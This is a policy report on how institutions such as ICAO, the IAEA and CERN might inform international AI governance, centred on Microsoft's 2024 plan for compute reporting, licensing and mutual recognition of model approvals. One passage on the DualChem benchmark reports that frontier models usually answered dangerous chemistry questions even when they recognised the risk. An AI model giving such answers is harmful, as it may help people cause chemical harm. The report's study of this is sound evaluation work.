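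Microsoft studied the IAEA and CERN later. In October 2023 it invited outside experts to a workshop at its headquarters in Redmond, and in May 2024 it published their case studies in the book *Global Governance*. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz wrote the chapter on ICAO, Trevor Findlay the one on the IAEA, and Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s, the one on that laboratory. The book does not recommend copying any of these bodies, and in his foreword Brad Smith treats the choice of analogy as less important than the functions AI governance needs to perform.

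The three bodies grew up under conditions that AI only partly shares.

| Condition | ICAO | IAEA | CERN | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical choke point | Aircraft must land at airports that states control | Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Not needed, since countries join to use the machines | Training needs thousands of chips, but a copy of the weights fits on a portable drive |
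| Agreed measurements | Noise limits, flight recorders, accident investigations | Kilograms of nuclear material | Experiments that other physicists can check | Operations used in training, but no accepted measure of danger |
| Great powers | A common interest in safe flights | Washington and Moscow both wanted few nuclear states | Western European governments wanted to keep up with the US | The US and China compete |
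| Main owners | Airlines and manufacturers, private and state | Governments, in the early decades | Member states | Mostly private companies |

### From expert panel to closed market

ICAO came out of a 1944 conference in Chicago, where 52 nations negotiated a treaty on civil aviation, the Chicago Convention, during the Second World War. ICAO now has 193 member states. The treaty covers matters such as who may fly over whose territory, and it leaves the technical detail to annexes that ICAO can revise without a new treaty.

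The standard on safety management systems shows how this works. It asks airlines and national regulators to have set procedures for finding and handling hazards, and to name the people responsible. That makes it a closer precedent for AI than a standard for, say, a collision alarm, because the laws on frontier models in California and the EU also require companies to describe how they manage risk. As Heffernan and Schwartz describe the process, a standard like this one goes through five steps:

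1. ICAO's Council, which consists of 36 states that the full membership elects for three years, refers a safety problem to the Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 people whom states nominate.
2. One of the Commission's 17 technical panels studies the problem and writes a draft. The panel's members are industry experts, and they do not represent the state that recommended them.
3. The Commission finalises the draft and sends it to the Council, where two-thirds of the members (24 of 36) must approve it.
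4. All member states then have three months to object. The standard takes effect four months after the Council's vote unless a majority (97 of 193) has disapproved.
5. Each state writes the standard into its own law. A state that wants to deviate must notify ICAO of the difference.

In the fourth step, silence counts as consent, so a standard can take effect without 193 parliaments voting on it. ICAO still typically needs about two years to get from a proposal to an adopted standard, which is fast for diplomacy. A standard for AI models that took as long would have to describe what to test without naming current models or methods.

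The US Federal Aviation Administration now requires every large commercial airline to have a safety management system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments to check their aviation laws and oversight, and leaves audits of airlines and airports to each country's own regulator. ICAO publishes its audit reports, including any serious safety concerns, but it cannot fine a government or ground an aircraft.

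Countries that fall short of ICAO standards are penalized by other states. The FAA runs its own assessments and rates each country as meeting the standards or not. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA also gave Mexico's regulator technical help, and it restored the higher rating in September 2023. The EU instead bans individual airlines from its airspace.

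ICAO's standards have force because the American and European markets are too big for most airlines to give up. If a small country downgraded another country's safety rating, it would have little effect. An AI body built the same way would depend on the same two governments, and no one would be able to downgrade the United States.

ICAO has also done much better on safety than on anything else. After the attacks of September 2001, countries went their own way on security, and the United States turns away foreign airlines that do not follow its screening rules. The EU lost patience with ICAO over carbon emissions and tried to apply its own trading scheme to foreign airlines. ICAO then produced a compromise, but China and Russia stayed out of its voluntary first phase. Governments all want to prevent crashes, but they disagree about who should pay for cleaner planes. An AI body could expect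 the same split, because most governments would agree that a model should not help anyone make a nerve agent but would agree on little about what content a model may produce.

### Smith's aeroplane

Smith's argument for ICAO concerned trade as much as safety. He wrote that, because of common standards, an aeroplane "does not need to be refitted mid-flight from Brussels to New York". He wanted the same for AI systems that one country had certified as safe.

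He set three requirements for an international code. It should build on the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI, give regulated developers a way to attest to the safety of their systems against internationally agreed standards, and provide for mutual recognition across borders. He wanted the EU, the United States and the rest of the G7 to begin together with India and Indonesia on a voluntary basis, and did not list China.

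The second requirement is weaker than the aviation practice it is modeled on, because developers attest to their own systems. In aviation, governments issue airworthiness certificates, and the Chicago Convention obliges states to accept each other's certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. Smith's licensing scheme would have added government approval, but a country that had not adopted it would have had only the developer's assurance to offer its partners.

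Aviation regulators also needed further agreements before they would rely on each other's work. The United States and the EU accept many of each other's approvals and findings under an agreement they made after deciding that their rules were compatible enough. The EU has similar agreements with other countries for machinery, medical devices and marine equipment.

AI rules were already diverging when Microsoft published its book. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a systemic risk in the EU, while its developer would not have had to report it under President Biden's order. Regulators could tolerate that difference, since the stricter one can ask for more. The lack of an agreed test for whether a model is safe is a harder problem, because an EU regulator would not know what a US certificate had established.

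AI systems also change faster than aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer gets a design approved and needs further approval for significant changes. AI developers retrain their models, change the filters around them and connect them to new tools, sometimes within weeks. A mutual recognition agreement would have to specify which of these changes invalidate the certificate. If all of them do, regulators will get more applications than they can process, and if none do, the certificate will soon describe a version no longer in use.

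Recognition can also spread a regulator's mistake. Regulators around the world accepted the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO had no power to ground the plane, so each country had to act for itself, and China grounded it two days before the United States did. Any agreement on AI would need to leave governments the same freedom to withdraw recognition at once, without waiting for the certifying country to admit an error.

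Smith's last, more ambitious idea was that high-risk AI systems might need additional international regulatory agencies modeled on ICAO. He meant systems that run critical infrastructure, or that could seriously violate fundamental rights or cause other significant harm.

Infrastructure and fundamental rights are odd subjects for an aviation-style agency. An AI system that balances one country's power grid does not normally cross a border, so foreign governments have less reason to inspect it than an arriving plane. Governments also differ sharply on fundamental rights. The AI products most like aircraft are the highly capable models, which a few companies build and sell everywhere, but for those Smith proposed national licences inside a voluntary code. ICAO writes standards and audits governments but leaves regulation to them, so it is not a regulatory agency either.

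A government can refuse entry to a model that runs on its developer's servers, much as it can to an aircraft. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for about four weeks after Italy's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run their own copies, and a government has no single service to block. The analogy with ICAO is therefore reasonable for commercial services such as Microsoft's but poor for open models.

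### Certifying countries

Two months after Smith's essay, twelve researchers and policy specialists described how an ICAO for AI might gain enforcement power. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or individual AI projects. One of the twelve, Owen Larter, worked on AI policy at Microsoft.

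The organisation would check whether a country's AI rules met an international standard and whether the country enforced them. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so uncertified countries would lose customers and suppliers, and face more pressure to join, each time another country was certified.

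In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack thought a few major players could start with minimum standards and rely on trade to spread them. They left out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expected to need separate rules.

The proposal drew on ICAO, on the UN's shipping agency and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force is perhaps the best evidence that the method can work. The G7 started it in 1989, and it has no treaty and only 39 members, yet about 200 economies have adopted its recommendations. Since 2010 it has published lists of countries that fall short. It does not order anyone to punish them, but banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries as risky and charge them more or delay their payments. Julia Morse, who wrote the book's historical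 chapter, calls this pressure extremely effective.

Both Smith and Trager's group want countries to trust each other's approvals, but they differ on what should happen to countries outside the arrangement. Such a country would miss the convenience of mutual recognition under Smith's code, but would lose trade under the group's certification scheme. Smith's code would attract governments that already want to regulate, while the certification scheme might also persuade some that don't.

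The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell from a chair or a medicine whether somebody used an uncertified model to design it, whereas a bank can see that a payment comes from a listed country. Certifying whole countries would help a little, since officers would only have to check where goods come from, but it would not help when a factory in a certified country uses AI from an uncertified one over the internet. The ban would also invite complaints under trade law, which limits discrimination between similar products from different countries.

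The chip ban is easier to enforce because chips are physical goods with few makers, but it puts less pressure on a country that makes its own chips or has already bought enough. The scheme would work best against small and medium-sized countries that might otherwise attract developers with lax rules. Using it against China or the United States would amount to a trade war, which a government is unlikely to start over a missing certificate.

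### What nuclear inspectors do

The IAEA was first proposed as a clearinghouse for nuclear material rather than an inspectorate. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that advanced nuclear countries should give some of their nuclear material to an agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957, but it never became a clearinghouse, because more countries started their own programmes and the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply friendly countries directly.

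The IAEA's inspection powers grew gradually. Its safeguards, which are checks against the secret diversion of nuclear material to weapons, were voluntary at first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made them compulsory for states without nuclear weapons. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, the agency negotiated stronger powers in the Additional Protocol, which most states have accepted.

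A state under safeguards declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then checks the declaration. Its roughly 200 inspectors visit sites and compare the state's records with what they find. They seal containers so that nobody can open them unnoticed, and cameras record what happens between visits. Laboratories analyse samples, and other staff study satellite images and public information. In extreme cases the agency also uses intelligence from member states.

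If the numbers do not match, the agency's 35-member board can declare the state in violation and report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. No state has a veto on the board, where most votes need only a simple majority, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions or the use of force.

In return for inspections, the agency helps poorer members plan their energy supply, use nuclear technology and handle it safely. Many governments let foreign inspectors in because they wanted access to the technology, and Findlay thinks such a bargain can decide whether a new international regime succeeds.

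### The North Korean case

North Korea's case shows how far the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can reach. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and declared its nuclear material in 1992. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the agency referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

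The UN Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 and has not rejoined. The Council first imposed serious sanctions in October 2006, in Resolution 1718, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Morse's chapter wrongly dates these sanctions to 1996.

The inspectors used sample analysis to expose North Korea's false declaration thirteen years before the Council took enforcement action. That was a remarkable success for an agency with no police. Enforcement needed the agreement of governments that had other worries about North Korea, which had already built a bomb by the time they agreed.

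The system still has some use despite one failure, since most of the states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons still do not have them. Morse attributes the regime's strength partly to luck, because American and Soviet interests coincided on this issue. Findlay describes the early International Atomic Energy Agency as in many respects an American project, and the United States still pays up to a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

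The Security Council veto is the worst part of the precedent for AI. The United States and China have the most advanced AI companies, and both can veto any resolution there. If an AI inspectorate had to refer violations to the Council, the Council might act against a country such as North Korea but never against the United States or China.

### What an AI inspectorate could count

Nuclear inspectors measure quantities of material, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a first bomb. Better algorithms do not change that figure, but they reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep revising its threshold and negotiate each revision.

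Counting also works for nuclear material because a kilogram of plutonium missing from a store leaves the stock a kilogram short of the records. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so stocktaking could not detect the theft. Safeguards on weights could still include monitoring who has access to a server.

Chips are closer to uranium, because the number needed for a large training run is hard to hide from an inspector who knows how many chips a country has bought. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, completing a training run of 10^26 operations within 90 days would take about 13,000 chips running continuously. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, they would draw about 19 megawatts. This supports the idea in OpenAI's 2023 post that an agency could track compute and energy use. An inspector with a chip count would still have to distinguish a training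 run from a scientific simulation, as cloud operators do.

The physical choke points for nuclear weapons and AI also come at different stages. A country that has material for a bomb still needs to shape it into an explosive and find a way to deliver it. With AI, most of the industrial effort comes before the model exists, and a thief who gets the weights can skip it. Findlay warns that any citizen of any state might misuse AI, whereas few people could ever obtain weapons-grade material.

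The nuclear inspection system also focuses on the wrong countries to be a model for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five that had them in the 1960s accept inspections only voluntarily. OpenAI's founders wanted their proposed agency to inspect the leading AI developers, most of which work in two countries with nuclear weapons. The agency would have to start with inspections in those countries, which the IAEA has never been able to compel.

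It is also unclear what such an agency could offer in exchange. Poorer countries might accept rules in return for computing power or access to good models, much as they once accepted nuclear safeguards in return for reactors. Open models make that offer less attractive, because governments can already download them for free. The United States and China do not need the offer, and they would join only if each feared the other's unsupervised models more than it disliked foreign inspectors.

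The IAEA's work on accidents may be a more useful precedent than its safeguards. Nuclear safety has its own treaties, but governments report voluntarily, the agency recommends standards, and visiting teams of international and national experts suggest improvements. Even the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 did not lead to compulsory inspections. Findlay says the agreed standards tend towards the lowest common denominator, but also that state performance has improved over the years. A voluntary AI code of the kind Smith wanted would probably have similar results, doing some good but less than its supporters hoped.

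The last difference is ownership, which also concerns Microsoft. In the 1950s governments ran almost the whole nuclear industry, so an agreement between governments covered most of it. The IAEA kept companies at a distance, which Findlay regards as a long-standing flaw. Uranium mining companies still had influence, and pressed the governments of countries with large deposits, including Australia and Canada, to have natural uranium exempted from safeguards.

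Findlay wants companies involved in AI governance from the beginning, and he mentions the International Labour Organization, a UN body where employers and trade unions sit beside governments, as an alternative design. This design has the advantage of putting lobbying on the record, but an AI version would need a counterpart to the trade unions, and it isn't obvious who could represent everyone who uses AI or loses a job to it.

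### What a CERN for AI would share

Twelve European governments agreed to create CERN in the early 1950s because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them, and because they wanted scientists from countries that had recently been at war to work together. It was formally established in September 1954. It carries out no inspections and sets no rules for other laboratories. By about 2023 it had 23 member states, all European except Israel, and some 3,400 staff who ran its machines for more than 13,000 visiting physicists.

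The founding treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member sends two delegates to the governing Council, typically an official and a scientist. Members pay in cash according to their national income over the previous three years, and the Council caps the largest share so that no country feels it is paying for the others. Each country has a vote, but on important financial questions the finance committee's recommendations also need the support of members that provide 70 per cent of the money.

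Marcus had suggested a similar body for AI safety, and a shared particle accelerator has several possible counterparts in AI. Countries could share a large computer for academics to train and study models, which would extend Microsoft's suggestion to open the American research resource to allied universities. Alternatively, they could share a laboratory for safety research or build a frontier model together. All three would need chips and staff, but each would raise quite different objections.

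Open publication causes no trouble for a shared computer, because its users could decide what to release. It mostly helps a safety laboratory, since a method for testing models is useful to everyone. It becomes a serious problem for a jointly built frontier model. A faithful copy of CERN would publish the model's weights, and people planning attacks could then use the model. If the members kept the weights secret, they would have to decide which governments could use the model and for what. CERN's ban on military work would also be difficult to enforce, because the same model can plan a delivery route and an air raid.

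Llewellyn Smith expects an organisation that governs AI to consist mainly of its staff, with computing power it could buy fairly quickly. He suggests attaching it to an existing institution, which would save years of administration. A treaty is not essential, since the Institut Laue–Langevin, which runs a research reactor in Grenoble, is a private company under French law owned by French, German and British science organisations. He also points to SESAME, a physics facility in the Middle East whose members include Iran and Israel. UNESCO's sponsorship made it easier for some members to take part.

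An international body with a budget like CERN's could afford a large AI computing facility, at least by 2024 standards. In the UK edition of its blueprint, Microsoft said it would spend £2.5 billion ($3.2 billion) over three years on datacentres in Britain, including more than 20,000 of the most advanced chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, 20,000 chips would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The planned spending is a little over $1 billion a year, similar to CERN's annual budget of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs.

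The comparison with CERN makes a shared AI laboratory look cheaper to sustain than it would be, because physicists can use a collider for decades while a chip falls behind within a few years. CERN's members have kept their contributions roughly level in real terms as the laboratory grew. To stay at the frontier, a shared AI laboratory would have to ask for more money each time private companies built a larger machine. A laboratory that only studied models could manage with less, which is a good reason to prefer the safety laboratory.

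National income would be a fair basis for members' contributions to an AI laboratory, but CERN's spending rules would be awkward to apply. CERN compares each member's share of its contracts with that member's share of the budget. A country that pays 10 per cent and wins 8 per cent of the contracts has a ratio of 0.8, and its companies may get the chance to match a lower bid from a country with a higher ratio. An AI laboratory would spend much of its money on chips, and a few American designers dominate that market. The United States would therefore always win more than its share of contracts if it were a member, and if it were not, members' taxes would go largely to companies outside the group.

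CERN also never had to compete with private firms to make discoveries such as the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory modelled on it would compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for researchers and chips. Llewellyn Smith thinks that companies could take part as non-voting observers or associates. Microsoft could then attend the laboratory's meetings and might well also rent computers to it.

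## Microsoft's 2024 plan for sharing oversight between countries

In the foreword to Microsoft's May 2024 book on these bodies, Smith and Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that every institution they had studied did something AI would also need. ICAO writes standards, the IPCC builds agreement among scientists, and the Financial Stability Board watches for threats to the world's financial system on behalf of the G20 countries. Copying only one of them would leave out the others' work, so Smith and Crampton asked which functions AI governance has to perform and left open who should perform them.

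Microsoft also thought that the time for single institutions had passed. Governments signed treaties more readily at the end of the Second World War, and a body such as the IAEA could then take on one task after another. Cooperation in finance developed later and more loosely, through several groups that divide the work, and Microsoft expected AI governance to look more like that.

In its October 2023 response to Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) had already supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA that a second editor has not yet checked. The book describes in much more detail how such a regime might work.

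### Layers, outcomes and functions

Microsoft divided AI governance into three layers. Industry standards come first, because private companies develop most of the technology and see how it behaves in use. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and outside auditors can certify organisations that follow it. National laws such as the EU's AI Act form the second layer. The third is international agreements, which cover what one country cannot handle alone. In April 2024, for example, the American and British safety institutes agreed to work together on research and testing.

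Microsoft wanted three outcomes from the international layer. The first was for governments to manage the risks that affect every country, such as AI that speeds up work on biological weapons. The second was for their rules to be compatible enough that a company could satisfy several governments with the same work, which Microsoft called regulatory interoperability. The third was for people everywhere to be able to build and use AI, and Microsoft cited a planned network of computing centres that would start in Chile and the Dominican Republic.

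Four functions would produce these outcomes.

| Function | Bodies that perform it elsewhere | Microsoft's idea for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and managing worldwide risks | Financial Stability Board, IAEA | Governments tell each other where companies are training highly capable models |
| Setting common standards | ICAO, Financial Action Task Force | Safety institutes agree on tests and safeguards |
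| Building scientific agreement | IPCC | Experts report regularly on what AI can do and how to measure it |
| Widening access to resources | CERN, IAEA | Countries and companies share computing power, models and training in AI skills |

One function can serve several outcomes. For example, a common test for dangerous chemistry knowledge would help governments spot risky models and spare developers from running a different test in each country.

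Microsoft also drew on the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argued that international institutions serve three purposes. They can help information flow, as the IAEA does when it checks what nuclear material a state has declared. They can increase the consequences of breaking rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does by publicly listing countries that fall short in preventing money laundering. They can also make cooperation easier. For example, climate scientists from many countries work through the IPCC's established process, so governments do not have to organise a new one each time they need advice.

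Microsoft's plan would serve some of Keohane's purposes better than others. It would give governments a lot of information about who is training which models, and it would make cooperation easier by letting one country rely on another's approval. It would do less about rule breakers. A datacentre operator could lose its licence and a developer could lose access to rented chips, but the plan sets no particular penalty for a government that ignores a missing report.

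### From common tests to licensed datacentres

The detailed part of the plan deals with highly capable models. Two kinds of company have duties in it. One is the developer, and the other is the compute provider, which rents out or operates the datacentres where developers train and run their models. The plan has six steps:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, agree on which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards work.
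2. A developer tells its home government before it trains a highly capable model, and describes how it has assessed and reduced the risks.
3. Compute providers ask the developer for proof of this notice. They also tell their own home government when they give a customer a very large amount of compute.
4. The governments exchange this information and match the developer's notice with the provider's report.
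5. The provider's home government licenses it to serve such developers, on condition that it checks its customers and meets common security standards.
6. The developer's home government, or an assessor whom the safety institutes have accredited, approves the model against the common standards. Other countries recognise the approval, and providers check for it.

Microsoft wanted notification early and presented licences and approvals as later additions, because nobody yet had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities. The institutes would consult outside experts, much as ICAO does in its technical panels, and meet once or twice a year, perhaps alongside the AI summits that Britain had started. The US–UK agreement could become the basis of a wider exchange. Microsoft cited the "123 agreements" that the United States signs before transferring significant amounts of nuclear material to another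 country as a precedent, because they also open the way to technical exchanges.

Under the 2024 plan, home governments would do all the enforcing, and no international inspectors would visit laboratories. Microsoft thought this would reassure countries that feared inspections might leak sensitive information. The 2023 blueprint had already proposed that datacentre operators report suspiciously large training runs. The 2024 plan added a second report, to a second government, so that the two governments could check their reports against each other.

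### A training run that crosses a border

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model on 30,000 chips rented for 60 days from a Japanese provider with a datacentre near Tokyo. Canada and Japan have agreed on a threshold of 10^26 operations. At 10^15 operations a second each, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the rules apply.

The Canadian company notifies Ottawa and receives proof that it has done so, perhaps a reference number. The Japanese provider asks for this proof before giving the company access to the chips. The provider also tells Tokyo that a Canadian customer has booked 30,000 chips for 60 days. The two governments compare the name, dates and approximate size, which match. When the model is finished, Canada's safety institute tests it and Ottawa approves it. Japan accepts the approval without repeating the tests, and the provider may then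 host the model for customers.

Now suppose the company does not notify Ottawa, on the grounds that its model will need only 5 × 10^25 operations. The provider's report to Tokyo shows that the company had enough computing capacity for about three times as many, and Tokyo passes this on. Ottawa can then ask the company how it used the rest. The mismatch alone would not prove that the company broke the rules, since it could have used most of the chips for small experiments or to run an older model for its customers.

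The example gets more awkward if the datacentre near Tokyo belongs to Microsoft. A provider answers to its home government, so Microsoft would report to the American government and get its licence there. Japan would learn of the training run on its own territory only if the American or Canadian government told it. Such cases would not have been rare, because Microsoft had announced more than $17.5 billion of investment in AI and cloud infrastructure in Australia, Britain, continental Europe and Japan. A single American licence for all those datacentres would have suited the company well. Host governments would probably want their own copy of each report, and the plan could require this without other changes.

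### Developers the scheme would miss

Matching requires two reports from companies that are independent of each other. The table shows how this changes with the developer and the datacentre.

| Developer and datacentre | Developer notifies | Provider reports to | What governments can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian developer, Japanese provider | Ottawa | Tokyo | Two independent reports |
| Developer outside the agreement, Japanese provider | Nobody, unless it volunteers | Tokyo | One report about a customer without proof |
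| Developer and provider both outside the agreement | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| American developer in its own datacentres | Washington | Washington | Two reports from the same company |

Microsoft suggested that a developer outside the agreement could choose to notify one of the participating countries. The developer would then have the proof it needed to rent chips from a licensed provider, which would otherwise have to refuse. Access to good datacentres might persuade some foreign developers to cooperate, but they would probably notify the country with the least demanding regulator.

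If the developer trains a model in its own country, on chips that no participating government supervises, there is no report. This would be true of a Chinese company using a Chinese datacentre unless China joined. Other governments would find out about the model when it was released. They could forbid licensed providers to host it until somebody had tested it, but if the company had published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run a copy.

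EU law handles part of this problem differently. Any developer that puts a model above the EU's threshold on the European market must notify the European Commission, wherever the developer has its headquarters. This covers foreign companies that a rule for home governments would miss, but only those that want European customers.

The other gap is inside the agreement, and it concerns developers that own their datacentres. Matching works only if a developer that hides a training run cannot rely on its cloud provider to hide it too. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own machines. It would send Washington both the developer's notice and the provider's report, and one Google department could copy the other's figures. In 2023 Smith answered worries about competition by saying that any company could build its own datacentre, but each developer that did so would remove one independent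 report from the scheme.

Governments would need another source of information about such companies. Chip makers could report their sales. Power companies could report unusually heavy use, since the 30,000 chips in the example would draw about 45 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each. Neither record would show what the chips had done, so somebody would still have to check the company's logs.

Microsoft's position is somewhere between these cases. It is a compute provider, and in 2024 its best-known AI customer was OpenAI, in which it had invested billions of dollars. According to the AGORA summary, the two companies also had a joint safety board that reviewed frontier models before release. Governments would have received separate reports from each company, but a provider with so much money in a developer has less reason to expose it than a provider with no stake. Microsoft did not propose a rule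 for providers that own a stake in their customers, such as requiring an outside auditor to check the provider's figures.

### One agency or many

Two months before Microsoft's book appeared, the Carnegie Endowment made the general case for dividing the work. It expected AI to end up with a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. Climate policy already works like this, with treaties, the IPCC, several funds, the development banks, the G20 and a coalition of cities each doing part of the work. Carnegie's four functions for AI are almost the same as Microsoft's.

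Carnegie thought this arrangement suited AI because governments must work on different problems at once, from understanding the science to regulating military uses, and no single body would be good at all of them. Membership can vary with the subject. Every country might join a scientific assessment, while a smaller group with similar values could move faster on security. Companies could be full members where governments need their help. Governments can also start with declarations and voluntary norms, without waiting for a treaty.

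Carnegie acknowledged that institutions without a central coordinator may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and that citizens find it harder to hold any government responsible. Countries that dislike one forum can also go to another or found a rival, which is especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China. Carnegie cited cyberspace as an example of a field that had fragmented badly.

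Something similar was happening by November 2026, when the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains for AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (SI). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The first five also belong to the network of safety institutes. Asked about the declaration, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field.

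The strongest argument for a single agency is that it could match reports more easily and completely than governments working in pairs. If governments exchanged reports in pairs, as the United States and Britain might under their agreement, ten countries would need 45 channels, while a central register would need ten. A register could also add up figures that no single government sees. A developer could split the run in the example between two providers in different countries, using 30,000 chips for 30 days at each. Each provider would then supply about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold of 10^26, and neither would have to report. An agency that received reports on all large customers, including those below the threshold, could notice that the same company had booked both machines.

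A single agency could also send inspectors to developers that own their datacentres, which would close the one gap in oversight that more paperwork cannot. Its inspectors would apply the same threshold everywhere, whereas home governments may be tempted to be lenient with companies they regard as national champions.

The objections are mostly political. The United States and China would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable companies, and Microsoft's plan leaves inspection to home governments because countries fear leaks. An agency that only kept the register would avoid inspections and still catch split training runs. However, foreign spies would try hard to get its list of every large AI project among its members. Such an agency would still be better than 45 separate channels, and it would fit into Microsoft's plan, which leaves open how governments should exchange reports.

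### Safety institutes after 2024

Microsoft released a revised edition of the book in September 2024, after more than a dozen discussions of the first. According to Microsoft's note on the revision, participants had urged the company to insist more clearly that policy should rest on strong science, and to close the gaps where policymakers had moved ahead of the science. Some suggested learning from drug regulation and cybersecurity. Many wanted a mix of old and new institutions, including the safety institutes, the summits and a regular report on the state of the science. Smith and Crampton described the UN as well placed to build agreement among governments.

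The emphasis on science was justified, because the plan's approvals are worth little without accepted tests. Microsoft was still working on testing in June 2025. Its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which introduced a podcast series with experts from other fields, began with basic questions such as who should test models, at what stage, and how anyone can know the results are reliable.

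The network of safety institutes that Microsoft had hoped for began in November 2024, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute when Microsoft wrote its book. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

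The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their first guidance for outside organisations that test models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance's four subjects: choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance, and keeping records that help find errors.

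Microsoft's plan requires comparable test results. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering a dangerous question correctly each time it is asked. A Canadian tester who asks each question once will record about 20 per cent, while a Japanese tester who asks ten times and counts the best answer will record about 89 per cent, if the attempts are independent. Neither has made a mistake, but Japan could not sensibly rely on the Canadian figure. The guidance should reduce such differences, but its four subjects are all about measurement. Before one country could recognise another's approval, they would also have to agree on which score should stop a release.

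Secrecy is another difficulty. Canada's institute argued in a paper for the network that testers should state their aims and methods clearly but withhold sensitive details, such as the data they use to test for knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent American set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with the US government's testing centre and tried it on about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the answers right, while the best got about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, so a foreign government would have to accept the results on trust or persuade Washington to share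 the questions.

That centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It remains in the network but, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. The government hired a director in April who was gone within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

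Two former officials told the agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

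Some people think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Published results would be more useful to other members of the network. Under Microsoft's plan, Japan would accept an American approval because it trusted the American tests. It can hardly judge those tests if it cannot read about them and the centre's independence is in doubt. The Fable 5 directive of June 2026 was also far from the spirit of the plan. Washington used its export powers to keep foreigners away from an American model, whereas under Microsoft's plan its approval would have helped the model enter other countries.

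### The G7 code and its reporting framework

For AI regulation in general, Microsoft relied on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started at the G7 in May 2023. That October the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code encourages them to help write international technical standards and to prioritise problems such as climate change, health and education. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting a similar approach, and by May 49 countries had formed a group to back the process. This was close to what Smith had asked for in June 2023.

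The code is so general that two companies can claim to follow it while doing quite different things. In March 2024 the G7's digital ministers therefore asked the OECD to develop a way of monitoring how companies apply it. The OECD began work on a reporting framework in April, with a first version due for review in June. Companies that adopted the code would voluntarily describe how they carried out each of its actions.

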